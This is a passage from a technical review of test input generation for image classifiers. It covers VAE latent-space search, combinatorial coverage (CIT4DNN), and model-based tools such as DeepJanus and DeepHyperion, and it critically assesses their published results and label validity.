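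Kang and colleagues count the confusion as a success. They argue that if a search can reach only realistic images, and the classifier handles realistic images well, then only an image that really lies between two classes can confuse it. The study supports this argument. But such images also deceive people, as the title implies, and if people can't decide between a 4 and a 9, neither answer from the classifier is a mistake. The image is also invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, since nobody can label it confidently. Riccio and Tonella later had independent people label SINVAD's images for their own assessment.

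SINVAD's images are still useful for locating the classifier's decision boundary. On MNIST, the gap between the classifier's two highest scores averaged 0.06 for these images and 0.996 for ordinary test digits. A tester can look at the generated images and judge whether the classifier changes its answer roughly where a person would.

Kang and colleagues also used the search in a way that depends less on the label of any single image. They ran 1,000 searches for each pair of digits and defined the class escape rate as the share that reached the target class. A high rate suggests that the classifier confuses the pair easily. To test this, they trained classifiers on data with some labels deliberately mixed between two classes. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the escape rate's correlation with the amount of mixing was 0.877 on MNIST, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary test error. With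 heavier mixing, the test error was almost as informative. However, the experiment measured each escape rate against that of a classifier trained on clean labels, which a tester who suspects bad labels will not have.

### Asking the VAE for a class

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, used a conditional VAE so that each generated image would come with its correct label. A plain VAE doesn't provide labels, as *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) points out. A conditional VAE receives the class label along with the image during training and can then generate images of a requested class, like a class-conditional GAN. The requested class serves as the correct label, as in Song and colleagues' attack.

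The tool also uses a second VAE, trained on the latent vectors of the first. An ordinary VAE's latent vectors don't exactly follow a standard normal distribution, so sampling from that distribution can produce vectors in regions the decoder has learned little about. The second VAE learns the vectors' actual distribution. To generate a test, the tool samples a vector $u$, which the second decoder turns into a latent vector for the first decoder, which then generates the image. If the classifier predicts a class other than the requested one, the tool keeps the image, unless $u$ is very close to the $u$ of an image already kept for the requested class.

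Byun and colleagues tried two ways of choosing $u$. One is plain random sampling. The other is particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate vectors move through the space, each influenced by its own progress and the group's. This search tries to raise

$$w_1\,\frac{e^{\sigma(u)} - 1}{e^{\sigma(u)} + 1} \;+\; w_2 \sum_i e^{-u_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma(u)$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the image, which the tool measures by switching off random neurons and seeing how much the output varies. The second term favours vectors near the origin, to keep the images plausible, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance the two terms.

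Each method ran until it had 1,000 images that the classifier labeled as something other than the requested class. A person then checked whether each image showed the requested class.

| Dataset | Method | Images generated | Time | Failures accepted by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 of 1,000 |
| MNIST | Random sampling | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 of 1,000 |
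| Fashion-MNIST | Search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 of 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random sampling | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 of 1,000 |

The search needed far fewer images, but measuring uncertainty made each one slow to evaluate, and more of its failures were false alarms. Byun and colleagues concluded that random sampling was better, at least with this fitness function. At 1.7 seconds per MNIST image, a human check of 1,000 failures takes 28 minutes, longer than either method took to generate them. Including that time strengthens their conclusion, since each accepted failure then takes about 9 seconds with the search and 3 seconds with random sampling.

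The MNIST figures also show why even a good generator causes many false alarms. Random sampling produced 337 rejected failures out of 300,256 images, or about one in 900. But the classifier was so accurate that true misclassifications were nearly as rare, at about one in 450, so bad images from the generator made up a third of all reported failures. Testing a more accurate classifier therefore requires a more reliable generator to keep that share from growing.

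### Covering combinations of latent ranges

None of these tools measures how much of the latent space the tests have explored. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) proposed a way to measure this after an automated validator removes images unlike the training data. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turned the measure into a test input generator.

CIT4DNN adapts combinatorial interaction testing to the latent space of a VAE. A program with many settings has too many complete combinations to test, so the tester ensures that every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, occurs in at least one test. CIT4DNN treats the latent variables as the settings. In a well-trained VAE, each variable may control some property of the image, such as the slant or thickness of a digit, but the tester doesn't need to know which. CIT4DNN divides each variable's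 scale into ranges that are equally likely under the standard normal distribution.

Take a latent space with four dimensions and three ranges in each: low (below −0.43), middle, and high (above 0.43). Testing every complete combination takes $3^4 = 81$ images. Covering every pair of ranges takes only nine:

| Test | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
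| 2 | Low | Middle | Middle | High |
| 3 | Low | High | High | Middle |
| 4 | Middle | Low | Middle | Middle |
| 5 | Middle | Middle | High | Low |
| 6 | Middle | High | Low | High |
| 7 | High | Low | High | High |
| 8 | High | Middle | Low | Middle |
| 9 | High | High | Middle | Low |

In any two columns, each of the nine pairs, from low–low to high–high, appears exactly once. Such a table is called a covering array. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because two dimensions alone have nine pairs and each test covers only one. For each row, the tool draws a random number from each listed range and decodes the resulting vector.

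The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The MNIST VAE has nine useful dimensions, and Dola and colleagues divided each into 20 ranges, which gives $20^9$, or 512 billion, combinations. Covering all triples took 14,658 tests. Across their five datasets, covering all pairs took between 528 and 832 tests. The covering array doesn't depend on the images, so a tester can reuse it for any VAE with the same number of dimensions. Shuffling its columns gives a new set of tests with the same coverage.

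### Reaching rare images

Dola and colleagues also wanted images that random sampling would seldom produce. They define rarity by the latent vector's distance from the origin. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution lie in a shell around the origin, and vectors much closer or further out are rare. Byun and colleagues' plausibility term pulls vectors towards the origin, where the density is highest, but the region there is so small that few randomly drawn vectors fall in it.

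To generate rare images, the tester chooses a band of distances from the origin. CIT4DNN leaves out combinations of ranges that can't reach the band and covers the rest. If a vector drawn from one of these combinations misses the band, a constraint solver finds one that lies within both the ranges and the band. In a two-dimensional example, the band runs from 2.898 to 3.255, and the ranges are −0.67 to 0 for the first number and 0.67 to 3.25 for the second. The solver returns (−0.2, 3), which is about 3.01 from the origin.

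For the rarest MNIST band, random sampling covered only 88% of the triples after drawing 1.5 billion vectors in an hour, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,100 tests in 74 seconds.

The VAE is not conditional, so its images have no labels. Like DeepXplore, CIT4DNN reports a fault when two networks trained for the same task disagree. The table gives the share of generated images on which they disagreed, calculated from the published counts. The second column gives the highest possible disagreement on real test images, which is the sum of the two networks' error rates.

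| Dataset | Real test images (upper limit) | Common generated images | Rarest generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Disagreement also rose with rarity on a set of runway images, from 12.9% to 17.0%, but stayed at 6.0% on frames from a driving simulator. Dola and colleagues conclude that faults are more common among rarer images.

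Some of the "faults" are probably bad images, although the trend is real. Even the common generated images caused much more disagreement than real images could, perhaps because an unconditional latent space includes points between classes, which decode to ambiguous pictures. The problem should be worse in the rarest region, which holds about 0.01% of the distribution. If the 60,000 MNIST training digits followed that distribution, only about six would fall there, so the decoder would have had almost nothing to learn from. Dola and colleagues checked the realism of common images but not of rare ones, and expect that sampling too far out in the latent space will produce images unlike the training data. No person labelled the images on which the networks disagreed.

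*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) raises a different objection, that CIT4DNN searches for rare images rather than for the classifier's weaknesses. SINVAD does use the classifier to guide its search, so comparisons between the two tools bear on this objection. In five hours on MNIST, SINVAD found 842 disagreements. One pass of CIT4DNN found 671, and two passes found 1,339 in 50 seconds. When Duan and colleagues gave each tool 10,000 images, CIT4DNN found 718 disagreements and SINVAD found 264. An unguided tool can therefore compete with a guided one by being thorough. CIT4DNN's speed advantage is less certain, because both tools took about ten seconds in Duan and colleagues' test.

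### An attacker's optimiser for testing

Byun and colleagues' search was slow because it had to measure the classifier's uncertainty. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, replaced it with projected gradient descent, a standard method for finding pixel perturbations. The tester picks a class $c$ and a random latent vector $z$, with each number between −1 and 1. Starting from $\delta = 0$, the search repeats

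$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(f(D(z + \delta,\, c)),\, c)\big)\Big)$$

Each step changes every latent number by $\alpha = 0.05$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ for class $c$. The clip operation then limits the total change in each number to $\epsilon = 0.5$. After 20 steps, the tool decodes $z + \delta$ and reports a failure if the classifier doesn't predict $c$. Stutz and colleagues had used essentially the same optimisation to create training images, but Speth and colleagues start from random vectors instead of encoded images and use a conditional VAE.

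They tested two MNIST classifiers and two classifiers of German traffic signs, which have 43 classes.

| Classifier | Failures with random sampling | Failures with gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% |

The search generated 10,000 MNIST tests in under 30 seconds, whereas Speth and colleagues put the time for Byun and colleagues' search at nearly an hour. But the faster search needs access to the classifier's gradients.

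Speth and colleagues calculated these rates by treating the requested class as the correct label, and they report no human check. They argue that the class condition keeps the search from moving between classes. It probably helps, since Stutz and colleagues' search crossed into neighbouring classes when one unconditional generator covered them all. It is no guarantee, though, because Byun and colleagues also used a conditional VAE, and a person rejected 69% of the MNIST failures their search found. The permitted change is also fairly large. Moving all 16 latent numbers of the traffic-sign VAE by 0.5 shifts the vector by 2, nearly as far as a typical starting vector lies from the origin.

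The results for individual signs could support either explanation. Only 2.6% of the "No Entry" images caused failures, compared with 99.9% of the "Bicycles Crossing" images. Speth and colleagues suggest that "No Entry" is robust because its design stands out from other signs. But the training set had 1,110 images of "No Entry" and only 270 of "Bicycles Crossing". With few examples, both the classifier and the VAE are likely to do badly.

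Speth and colleagues then grouped failures whose latent vectors lay close together, so that a person could look for a common cause. To test this, they planted a fault by mislabelling training images with bright edges, which made up 10% of the training set. Among the "No Passing" signs that the faulty classifier got wrong, the search found a group whose centre lay 0.41 from the average latent vector of bright-edged images. For the classifier without the fault, no group came closer than 1.09. This comparison, which Dunn and colleagues' experiment with planted faults lacked, makes the result more convincing. Finding such a group also doesn't require every image in it to have the right label.

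### What blur costs on complex images

All these tools work best on small, simple images. Byun and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, but its images were so blurred that the objects were not always recognisable, and they reported failure counts only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Speth and colleagues abandoned CIFAR-100 for the same reason.

Kang and colleagues measured how much encoding and decoding images with a VAE, without any search, lowers a classifier's accuracy. They used ImageNet test photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and a ten-class classifier. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% after a very deep VAE and 32.6% after a simple one. The classifier therefore misclassified at least half of the photographs it had originally classified correctly after the simple VAE processed them, and at least 12% after the very deep one did. A tool that compares the prediction for a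 generated image with the prediction for the original photograph would count all of these as failures, although the VAE caused them. Training a very deep VAE can take up to 99 GB of graphics memory, so Kang and colleagues used one that was already trained.

A VAE can also reconstruct an unusual image as a more typical one. VAEs with small latent spaces reconstructed one oddly written 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4. The reconstructed image may be sharp, but the seed's label is already wrong before the search starts.

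Full coverage in CIT4DNN means less when the VAE is weak, because covering every triple of latent ranges reveals little about the kinds of image that the VAE can't generate. Dola and colleagues compared three VAE designs and chose the best, a two-stage model like Byun and colleagues'. They then measured the share of real test images that had a generated image nearby, as judged by another network's internal features. It was 75% for MNIST but only 27% for the driving frames.

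Better VAEs reduce the problem. Duan and colleagues used a VAE that replaces latent vectors with entries from a learned codebook, and its images were closer to real data than a plain VAE's on all the measures they report. Other researchers used a different type of generator, and Maryam and colleagues later compared VAEs with GANs and diffusion models.

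## Searching hand-built input models with DeepJanus and DeepHyperion, 2020–2024

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion search parameters that people designed, such as the points that shape the outline of a digit or the course of a road, rather than a learned latent space. A drawing program or a driving simulator then turns these parameters into images. The search is otherwise much like one in a generator's latent space. It changes a short description of the image instead of its pixels, and uses the confidence margin or a similar score to move towards a mistake. For digits, it also assumes that the result still has the seed's label.

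A hand-built model needs no training data and doesn't blur its images. Each parameter has a known meaning, so testers can write rules that exclude impossible inputs. However, somebody has to build the model, and a changed input may not keep its label, because moving enough points can turn a 5 into a 6.

### Digits as curves and roads as points

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), Riccio and Tonella built one model for MNIST digits and another for roads. For a digit, the program Potrace converts the image to pure black and white, removes specks and traces a smooth outline made of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and control points that bend it. Moving one of these points deforms part of the outline, and a graphics library then redraws the digit as a 28 × 28 image. The outline stays smooth, so a small change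 looks more like different handwriting than like noise.

DeepJanus moves points independently, unlike the program that Stutz and colleagues used to draw letters. It can therefore produce many more shapes, but it cannot guarantee that the label stays the same.

A road is a smooth curve through a few control points. BeamNG, a driving simulator, renders it as a flat two-lane road through grass in clear weather. The tool rejects a road that crosses itself, leaves a fixed square, or ends where it starts. The network under test receives images from the car's camera and sets the steering angle. Each test is a whole drive.

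The driving task has a simpler oracle than digit recognition. The car should stay in its lane whatever the road's shape, so changing the road during the search can't make the expected label wrong. The tester only has to check whether the car should be able to handle the road.

### The frontier of behaviours

DeepJanus searches for a system's frontier of behaviours, a set of pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one input correctly and the other incorrectly. Riccio and Tonella reason that a good digit classifier should fail only when a digit has become unrecognisable or turned into another digit, while a poor classifier will fail on digits that anybody can read. The frontier's position therefore indicates the system's quality. They connect this to ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, which requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show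 that they are sufficiently implausible.

The search treats each pair as one candidate $x$ with members $m_1$ and $m_2$. It maximises

$$f_1(x) = \text{spars}(x, A) - k\,\text{dist}(m_1, m_2)$$

and minimises

$$f_2(x) = \begin{cases} \text{eval}(m_1)\cdot\text{eval}(m_2) & \text{if this product is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$A$ is an archive of the frontier pairs found so far, and the sparseness $\text{spars}(x, A)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest pair in $A$. This is the Euclidean distance between images for digits and an edit distance between sequences of bends for roads. The weight $k$ was 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads.

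For a digit, $\text{eval}$ is the confidence margin. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane during the drive, so it becomes negative when the car's centre of mass leaves the lane.

Suppose a pair starts as two nearly identical 5s, and the search then changes them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Margin of $m_1$ | Margin of $m_2$ | Product | $f_2$ |
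|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Close to the frontier | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| On the frontier | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −1 |
| Past the frontier | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The product shrinks as either margin approaches zero, and $f_2$ drops to −1 when exactly one member is misclassified. If both are misclassified, the product is positive again and the pair loses its good score. The search therefore stays near the border instead of moving deeper into the wrong class.

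Suppose the members of the frontier pair are 1.5 apart. To compare this pair with an archived pair, the tool matches the members in both possible ways, averages the two distances for each matching, and takes the smaller average. If one matching gives distances of 4.8 and 5.2 (average 5.0) and the other gives 5.4 and 5.6 (average 5.5), the pairs are 5.0 apart. If this is the nearest archived pair, $f_1 = 5.0 - 0.1 \times 1.5 = 4.85$. Every frontier pair has the same $f_2$, so the search compares them by $f_1$ alone, favouring pairs that are unlike those already found and whose members are close together.

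### How the search runs

DeepJanus uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. The tool works as follows:

1. Copy each seed and change the copy slightly, so that the two form a pair.
2. Evaluate the pairs and put any frontier pairs in the archive.
3. Select parents, preferring pairs that no other pair beats on both functions and, among equals, those in less crowded regions.
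4. Mutate one member of each selected pair by moving a randomly chosen point. Try again if the result breaks a rule of the model or is identical to its parent or partner.
5. Replace a few of the worst pairs with new ones made from seeds that have not yet led to an archived pair.
6. Evaluate the old and new pairs, update the archive, keep the best pairs and return to step 3.

Step 5, called repopulation, helps the search escape when it keeps producing variants of the same few inputs. The archive also limits repetition. A digit pair enters it automatically if its distance to the nearest archived pair is above 4, as in the invented example. Otherwise, the archive keeps whichever of the two pairs has members closer together. A lower threshold gives a more detailed frontier with more pairs.

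The search ran for 4,000 generations with 100 pairs on digits, and for 100 generations with 12 pairs on roads, where every evaluation requires a simulated drive. Riccio and Tonella later also tried the tool on photographed house numbers. Other researchers have since searched for similar boundaries in the latent space of a GAN.

### Comparing good and poor systems

Riccio and Tonella trained a better and a worse version of each system to test whether the frontier reflects quality. The two digit classifiers had the same design and training images, but a much lower learning rate left the worse one with 84.34% test accuracy, compared with 99.11% for the better one. The better driving network learned from 30 varied roads and the worse one from a single winding road.

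For each digit classifier, the researchers sent 90 misclassified frontier images to Mechanical Turk workers, who named the digit and rated their confidence. For roads, they used an American highway design guideline that recommends a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car.

| System | Failing inputs checked | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.11% accurate | 90 | 69 (77%) |
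| Digit classifier, 84.34% accurate | 90 | 82 (91%) |
| Driving network trained on varied roads | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Driving network trained on one road | 229 | 56 (24%) |

A digit is acceptable if the worker read it as the seed's digit, and a road is acceptable if it meets the guideline. In both tasks, the better system had fewer acceptable inputs among its failures. The better driving network failed on only one acceptable road, which exceeded the minimum radius by less than half a foot.

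The digit results fit the theory less well than the road results, since people still recognised the intended digit in most of the better classifier's failures. But they were often unsure. On a scale from −2 to 2, their mean confidence in the accepted images was 0.46 for the better classifier and 1.52 for the worse one. Some of the 69 images would probably not count as valid under Riccio and Tonella's later definition, which requires a confident label. Only one person judged each image, so the survey couldn't measure how often people would disagree.

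The guideline clearly classifies every road without a human judge, which is an advantage of a model whose parameters have physical meaning. But it is a recommendation for road builders, and a road can violate it and still be drivable. For the better network, the tightest curve on the rejected roads had an average radius of about 37 feet. Taking such a curve at 15 miles per hour produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g, which is uncomfortable but within the grip of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. Some of the 141 rejected roads may therefore reveal real weaknesses.

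### The size of the frontier

Riccio and Tonella also measured the frontier's radius, the average distance of its inputs from a simple reference input $\Omega$:

$$\text{radius}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m \in S} \text{dist}(m, \Omega)$$

For digits, the reference was the same digit in a computer font that resembles handwriting, and for roads, a straight road. They calculated one radius for the correctly handled members of the pairs and another for the failing members. The table shows the radius for the failing members, averaged over ten runs. The digit searches started from 5s.

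| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, digits | 10.60 | 10.33 |
| DeepJanus, roads | 57.2 | 55.6 |
| DLFuzz, digits | 9.89 | 9.98 |

The difference for digits is small but statistically significant. For roads, it is significant for the correctly handled members (p = 0.018) but not for the failing ones (p = 0.093). The paper does not make this distinction and describes the radius as significantly smaller for the worse system.

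The difference on digits is probably small partly because ordinary handwriting is already far from the font. DLFuzz barely changes its seeds, so its radius of about 9.9 is roughly how far out the seeds already are. The frontier is only slightly further out, and the radius measures that extra distance only coarsely.

The DLFuzz figures also do not differ significantly between the two classifiers. Riccio and Tonella conclude from DeepJanus's larger radius that it explores the frontier more thoroughly. This doesn't quite follow, because the radius measures distance from one reference image rather than variety, and DLFuzz keeps its changes small on purpose. Riccio and Tonella could not run DLFuzz on the driving task, since it alters single camera images and cannot change the road.

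People's judgments of the failures usually ranked the systems correctly. Pairs of workers compared an input from each system's frontier and judged which digit was easier to read or which road was easier to drive. Both workers chose the worse system's input in 77 of 100 digit comparisons and 79 of 100 road comparisons. Both chose the better system's input in 4 and 9 cases, respectively, and they disagreed in the rest.

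### MAP-Elites and the feature map

*DeepHyperion* describes what failures have in common, which a list of frontier pairs doesn't do. It arranges test inputs in a feature map, a grid whose axes are measurable features such as the boldness and rotation of a digit. Each cell holds the input the network handled worst among those found with that combination of features.

The search algorithm behind it is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* as a general method for finding many different good solutions. One of their examples is robot design. An ordinary search returns the fastest robot it can find, while MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot of every combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

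1. Create random solutions, measure the features and performance of each, and place them in the grid. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Choose a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its solution.
3. Measure the copy and find its cell. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time runs out.

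Weak solutions are as likely as strong ones to become parents, which keeps the search from settling on a few good regions. A changed copy may also land in a different cell and improve on the solution there. Nguyen and colleagues' search for fooling images similarly kept the highest-scoring image for each class.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can remain empty either because no solution has those features, as with a robot whose height and weight are physically incompatible, or because the search has failed to find one. A tester who sees an empty cell cannot tell which reason applies.

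In the version by Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, good performance means a low confidence margin. The tool uses the same digit and road models as DeepJanus and assigns each input to a cell by the rule

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i \cdot f_i \rfloor$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ sets the width of the cells, and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1 for the number of bright pixels and 0.5 for the total gap between parts of a digit, an image with 87 bright pixels and a total gap of 6.4 belongs in column 8 and row 3.

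The map grows whenever the search finds a value outside the map's current range. If the first input is in cell (2, 3) and a later one is in cell (5, 1), the map covers columns 2 to 5 and rows 1 to 3, or 12 cells, two of them filled. To compare tools, the researchers later rescaled all maps to the same ranges, with up to 25 cells along each axis.

### How people chose the axes

Zohdinasab and colleagues wanted axes that people would understand, so they started with what people notice in a digit. Three of the researchers looked at 30 MNIST images, named the features that seemed relevant and rated each image on a five-point scale. Two people rated each image and met to settle disagreements. The three then rated another 600 images, one person per image. They also wrote programs to measure the features, and kept the programs whose results correlated best with the ratings.

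| Feature | Best automatic measure | Agreement between raters | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Number of bright pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the non-black pixels | Not measured | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

Two ratings counted as agreement if they differed by at most one point. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would agree this often 52% of the time, so 66% agreement on smoothness is not much better than chance. The average angle of the curves barely correlated with the raters' smoothness scores (0.05), and the researchers dropped the feature.

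This failure is a good reason to check measures against human ratings. A map with average angle on one axis would have looked just as convincing, and testers would have drawn false conclusions from it. The rotation axis also calls for some caution, since a correlation of 0.43 means the measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in people's ratings.

For roads, four people rated the sharpness of the turns, the complexity of the shape and the range of directions. Their ratings correlated with the tightest curve radius, the number of turns and the number of 10-degree sectors that the road's directions covered, respectively, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.66. The researchers added two features of the drive, the car's average position in the lane and the variability of its steering.

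### Cells filled and failures found

Zohdinasab and colleagues gave each tool one hour on digits and ten hours on roads. They ran DeepHyperion separately for each pair of features, so the table shows its results as ranges. The digit searches again started from examples of the digit 5.

| Tool | Failures per digit run | Failures per road run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
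| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | Not applicable |

DeepHyperion's failures were also more varied. It found failures in more than 100 cells on every digit map, and on the map of rotation and boldness, it found them in over 250 more cells than the next best tool. If correctly handled inputs are also counted, it filled up to eight times as many cells as the other tools. On roads, it filled at least 48 more cells than DeepJanus on every map.

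The comparison is unfair to DeepJanus, which returns only its archive and leaves out pairs similar to those already there. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, repeated the experiment and counted every input the other tools generated. DeepHyperion still had a clear lead on digits, but its largest advantage in filled cells fell to about threefold. On roads, DeepJanus found failures in about as many cells as an improved version of DeepHyperion on two of three maps, including the map of lane position and steering variability, where DeepHyperion had originally led by 48 cells. The driving network was also newly trained, so the counting method may not explain the whole change.

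Nobody outside the project checked the labels of DeepHyperion's digits. The 2021 version required a changed digit to stay inside the image and differ from its parent, but the published checks don't limit its distance from the seed. The search also keeps rewarding lower margins, whereas DeepJanus stops rewarding a pair once both members are misclassified. Zohdinasab and colleagues themselves observe that some bold 5s in failing cells contain a circle and could pass for a 6 or a 9. The classifier may be right about those images, so the thousands of failures are an upper limit on the number of true misclassifications.

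### Reading a map

A finished map can show where failures concentrate. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated inputs that caused failures. They marked a cell as a likely cause of failure if this share exceeded 80% and the lower bound of its confidence interval exceeded 65%. On the digit maps, thin, left-leaning digits formed one such region.

These shares come from a search that selects for low margins, so the inputs are much harder to classify than typical handwriting with the same features. They therefore do not estimate how often the classifier will fail on thin, left-leaning digits in ordinary use.

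For the driving network, the clearest regions were on the maps that included the car's average position in the lane. Cars that drove close to the edge were likely to leave the lane, but this nearly describes the failure itself and doesn't show which roads cause it. The map that used only the number of turns and the tightest curve, both known before the drive, had no region with a high probability of failure.

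Zohdinasab also compared feature maps with two established methods that explain a network's predictions by highlighting the parts of an input that influence them. Software engineering experts completed 48 questionnaires for the study. In 28% of cases, they found none of the explanations useful, including those from the maps.

### Choosing better parents

The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, selects parents by a contribution score:

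$$\text{CS}(x) = \frac{\text{number of changed copies of } x \text{ that entered the map}}{\text{number of times the search selected } x}$$

An input the search has not yet selected has a score of 1. If the search has selected an input four times and three of the copies have filled an empty cell or replaced a weaker occupant, its score is 0.75. About half the time, the tool chooses parents at random, as before. Otherwise, it favours inputs with high scores.

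Zohdinasab found that, in five of six comparisons, this increased the number of cells with failures. The gain exceeded 120 cells on the map of rotation and discontinuity. On each digit map, the tool also found failures in at least 19 cells where the classifier had handled every training image correctly. A well-filled cell is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can handle all digits with those features, because two or three measurements leave out much of what determines the classifier's answer.

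DeepHyperion-CS also keeps each digit within a Euclidean distance of 2 from its seed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing four pixels from black to white produces that distance. The tool searches over curves instead of pixels, but it uses a pixel distance limit to keep the label valid, as the early perturbation-based tools did.

### Filling a chosen cell

DeepHyperion searches the whole map, but a tester may need many failures with one combination of features. For example, an application may receive many thin, slanted digits that were rare in the training data. DeepAtash targets the map cell for such a combination. It searches for inputs that are close to that cell, have a low margin and differ from the failures already found.

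Zohdinasab tried three ways of measuring how different two digits are. Measuring the distance between images in the latent space of a VAE gave the best results. The VAE was used only to measure distance, and the images still came from the hand-built curves. With the latent-space distance, DeepAtash found an average of 41 failures in or next to the target cell in one hour, compared with 17 for DeepHyperion-CS. In the target cell itself, the averages were 16 and 1.4. DeepAtash also did better on a film-review classifier, for which it replaced words with synonyms, added adjectives and duplicated sentences.

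On roads, DeepAtash found no failures in or near its three target cells, because simulating drives used up its ten hours. DeepAtash-LR solves this with a linear regression that predicts the result of a drive from the road's control points. It fits the regression to simulations run in the first part of its time, then simulates a road only if the prediction places it in or next to the target cell. It found an average of 5.3 failures in or next to each target cell, compared with 0.95 for DeepHyperion-CS.

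### Retraining on the failures

Zohdinasab then continued training each system on its original data plus part of the failures and tested it on the remaining failures. The ranges are for different pairs of features. The driving figures are the share of roads on which the car stayed in its lane.

| System | Ordinary tests, before | Ordinary tests, after | Generated failures, before | Generated failures, after |
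|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 99.11% | 99.23% to 99.24% | 0% | 99.0% to 99.9% |
| Film review classifier | 88.19% | 89.56% to 89.58% | 0% | 97.4% to 99.5% |
| Driving network | 100% | 93% to 100% | 0% | 57% to 75% |

The gains on ordinary digits and reviews are less convincing than they look. DeepAtash took its seeds from the test sets, so the extra training data contained slightly altered copies of examples that were still in the ordinary tests. The improvement on digits was 12 or 13 images out of 10,000, which training on these copies could explain. The evaluation also lacked a comparison with a network given the same additional training without the generated inputs.

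Similar doubts apply to the near-perfect results on the generated digits. The training and test halves came from the same searches and could include variants of the same seed, and every seed was a 5. A network could do well by learning to call that kind of shape a 5. Zohdinasab inspected some of the generated inputs, and all of those had kept their labels, which at least suggests that the network was not trained on wrong labels.

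The driving results are easier to trust because the ordinary tests used newly generated random roads. The network learned to handle more than half of the difficult roads but began to fail occasionally on ordinary ones.

### Doing without a hand-built model

All these tools need an input that people can describe with a manageable set of parameters. That is realistic for roads, since engineers already use simulators with adjustable scenes, and for digits, which consist of a few strokes. Nobody has a comparable set of parameters for photographs of dogs. Zohdinasab acknowledges that building a model for such images could take too much work to be practical and suggests using a generative network instead.

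A hand-built model also limits which faults a tester can find. The road model includes bends but no rain, hills or other traffic, so a tester who filled the whole map would still learn nothing about driving in the wet. These omissions are easy to list, whereas testers often don't know which kinds of image a learned generator leaves out.

DeepTheia, the last tool in the series, replaces both the hand-chosen features and the hand-built input model. It represents each image as a long list of numbers taken from an inner layer of the classifier under test or of another trained network. Principal component analysis then reduces this list to the few directions along which the images vary most, and these become the axes of the map. For ImageNet photographs, DeepTheia creates new images by giving Stable Diffusion the parent image and a prompt such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed".

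Zohdinasab reports that these automatic axes separated failures from correctly handled inputs better than the hand-chosen ones. Participants in a human study also found images from the same cell more alike than randomly chosen images. This supports using the maps to group failures.

However, the axes of a DeepTheia map have no names. A tester who finds many failures in one corner of a DeepHyperion map can tell from the axes that the digits there are, for example, thin and lean to the left. With DeepTheia, the tester has to look at the images and guess what they share, as Dunn and colleagues did when they looked for the planted faults in their classifiers. The expected label is also less certain, because a prompt only guides a diffusion model and the image may not show the requested class, although Zohdinasab writes that including the class in the prompt guarantees that it does.

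## Checking whether generated images are valid, 2021–2023

A test input generator can produce thousands of images in an hour, far more than anyone wants to check by hand. Software engineers therefore tried to automate the first check, which is whether an image shows anything from the task. Their validators check images with a VAE, the same kind of model that SINVAD uses to generate them. A VAE trained to compress and rebuild the training images should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction might indicate an invalid image.

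Riccio and Tonella then compared two such validators with human judgement. They also asked people to identify the class each image showed, which neither validator is designed to do.

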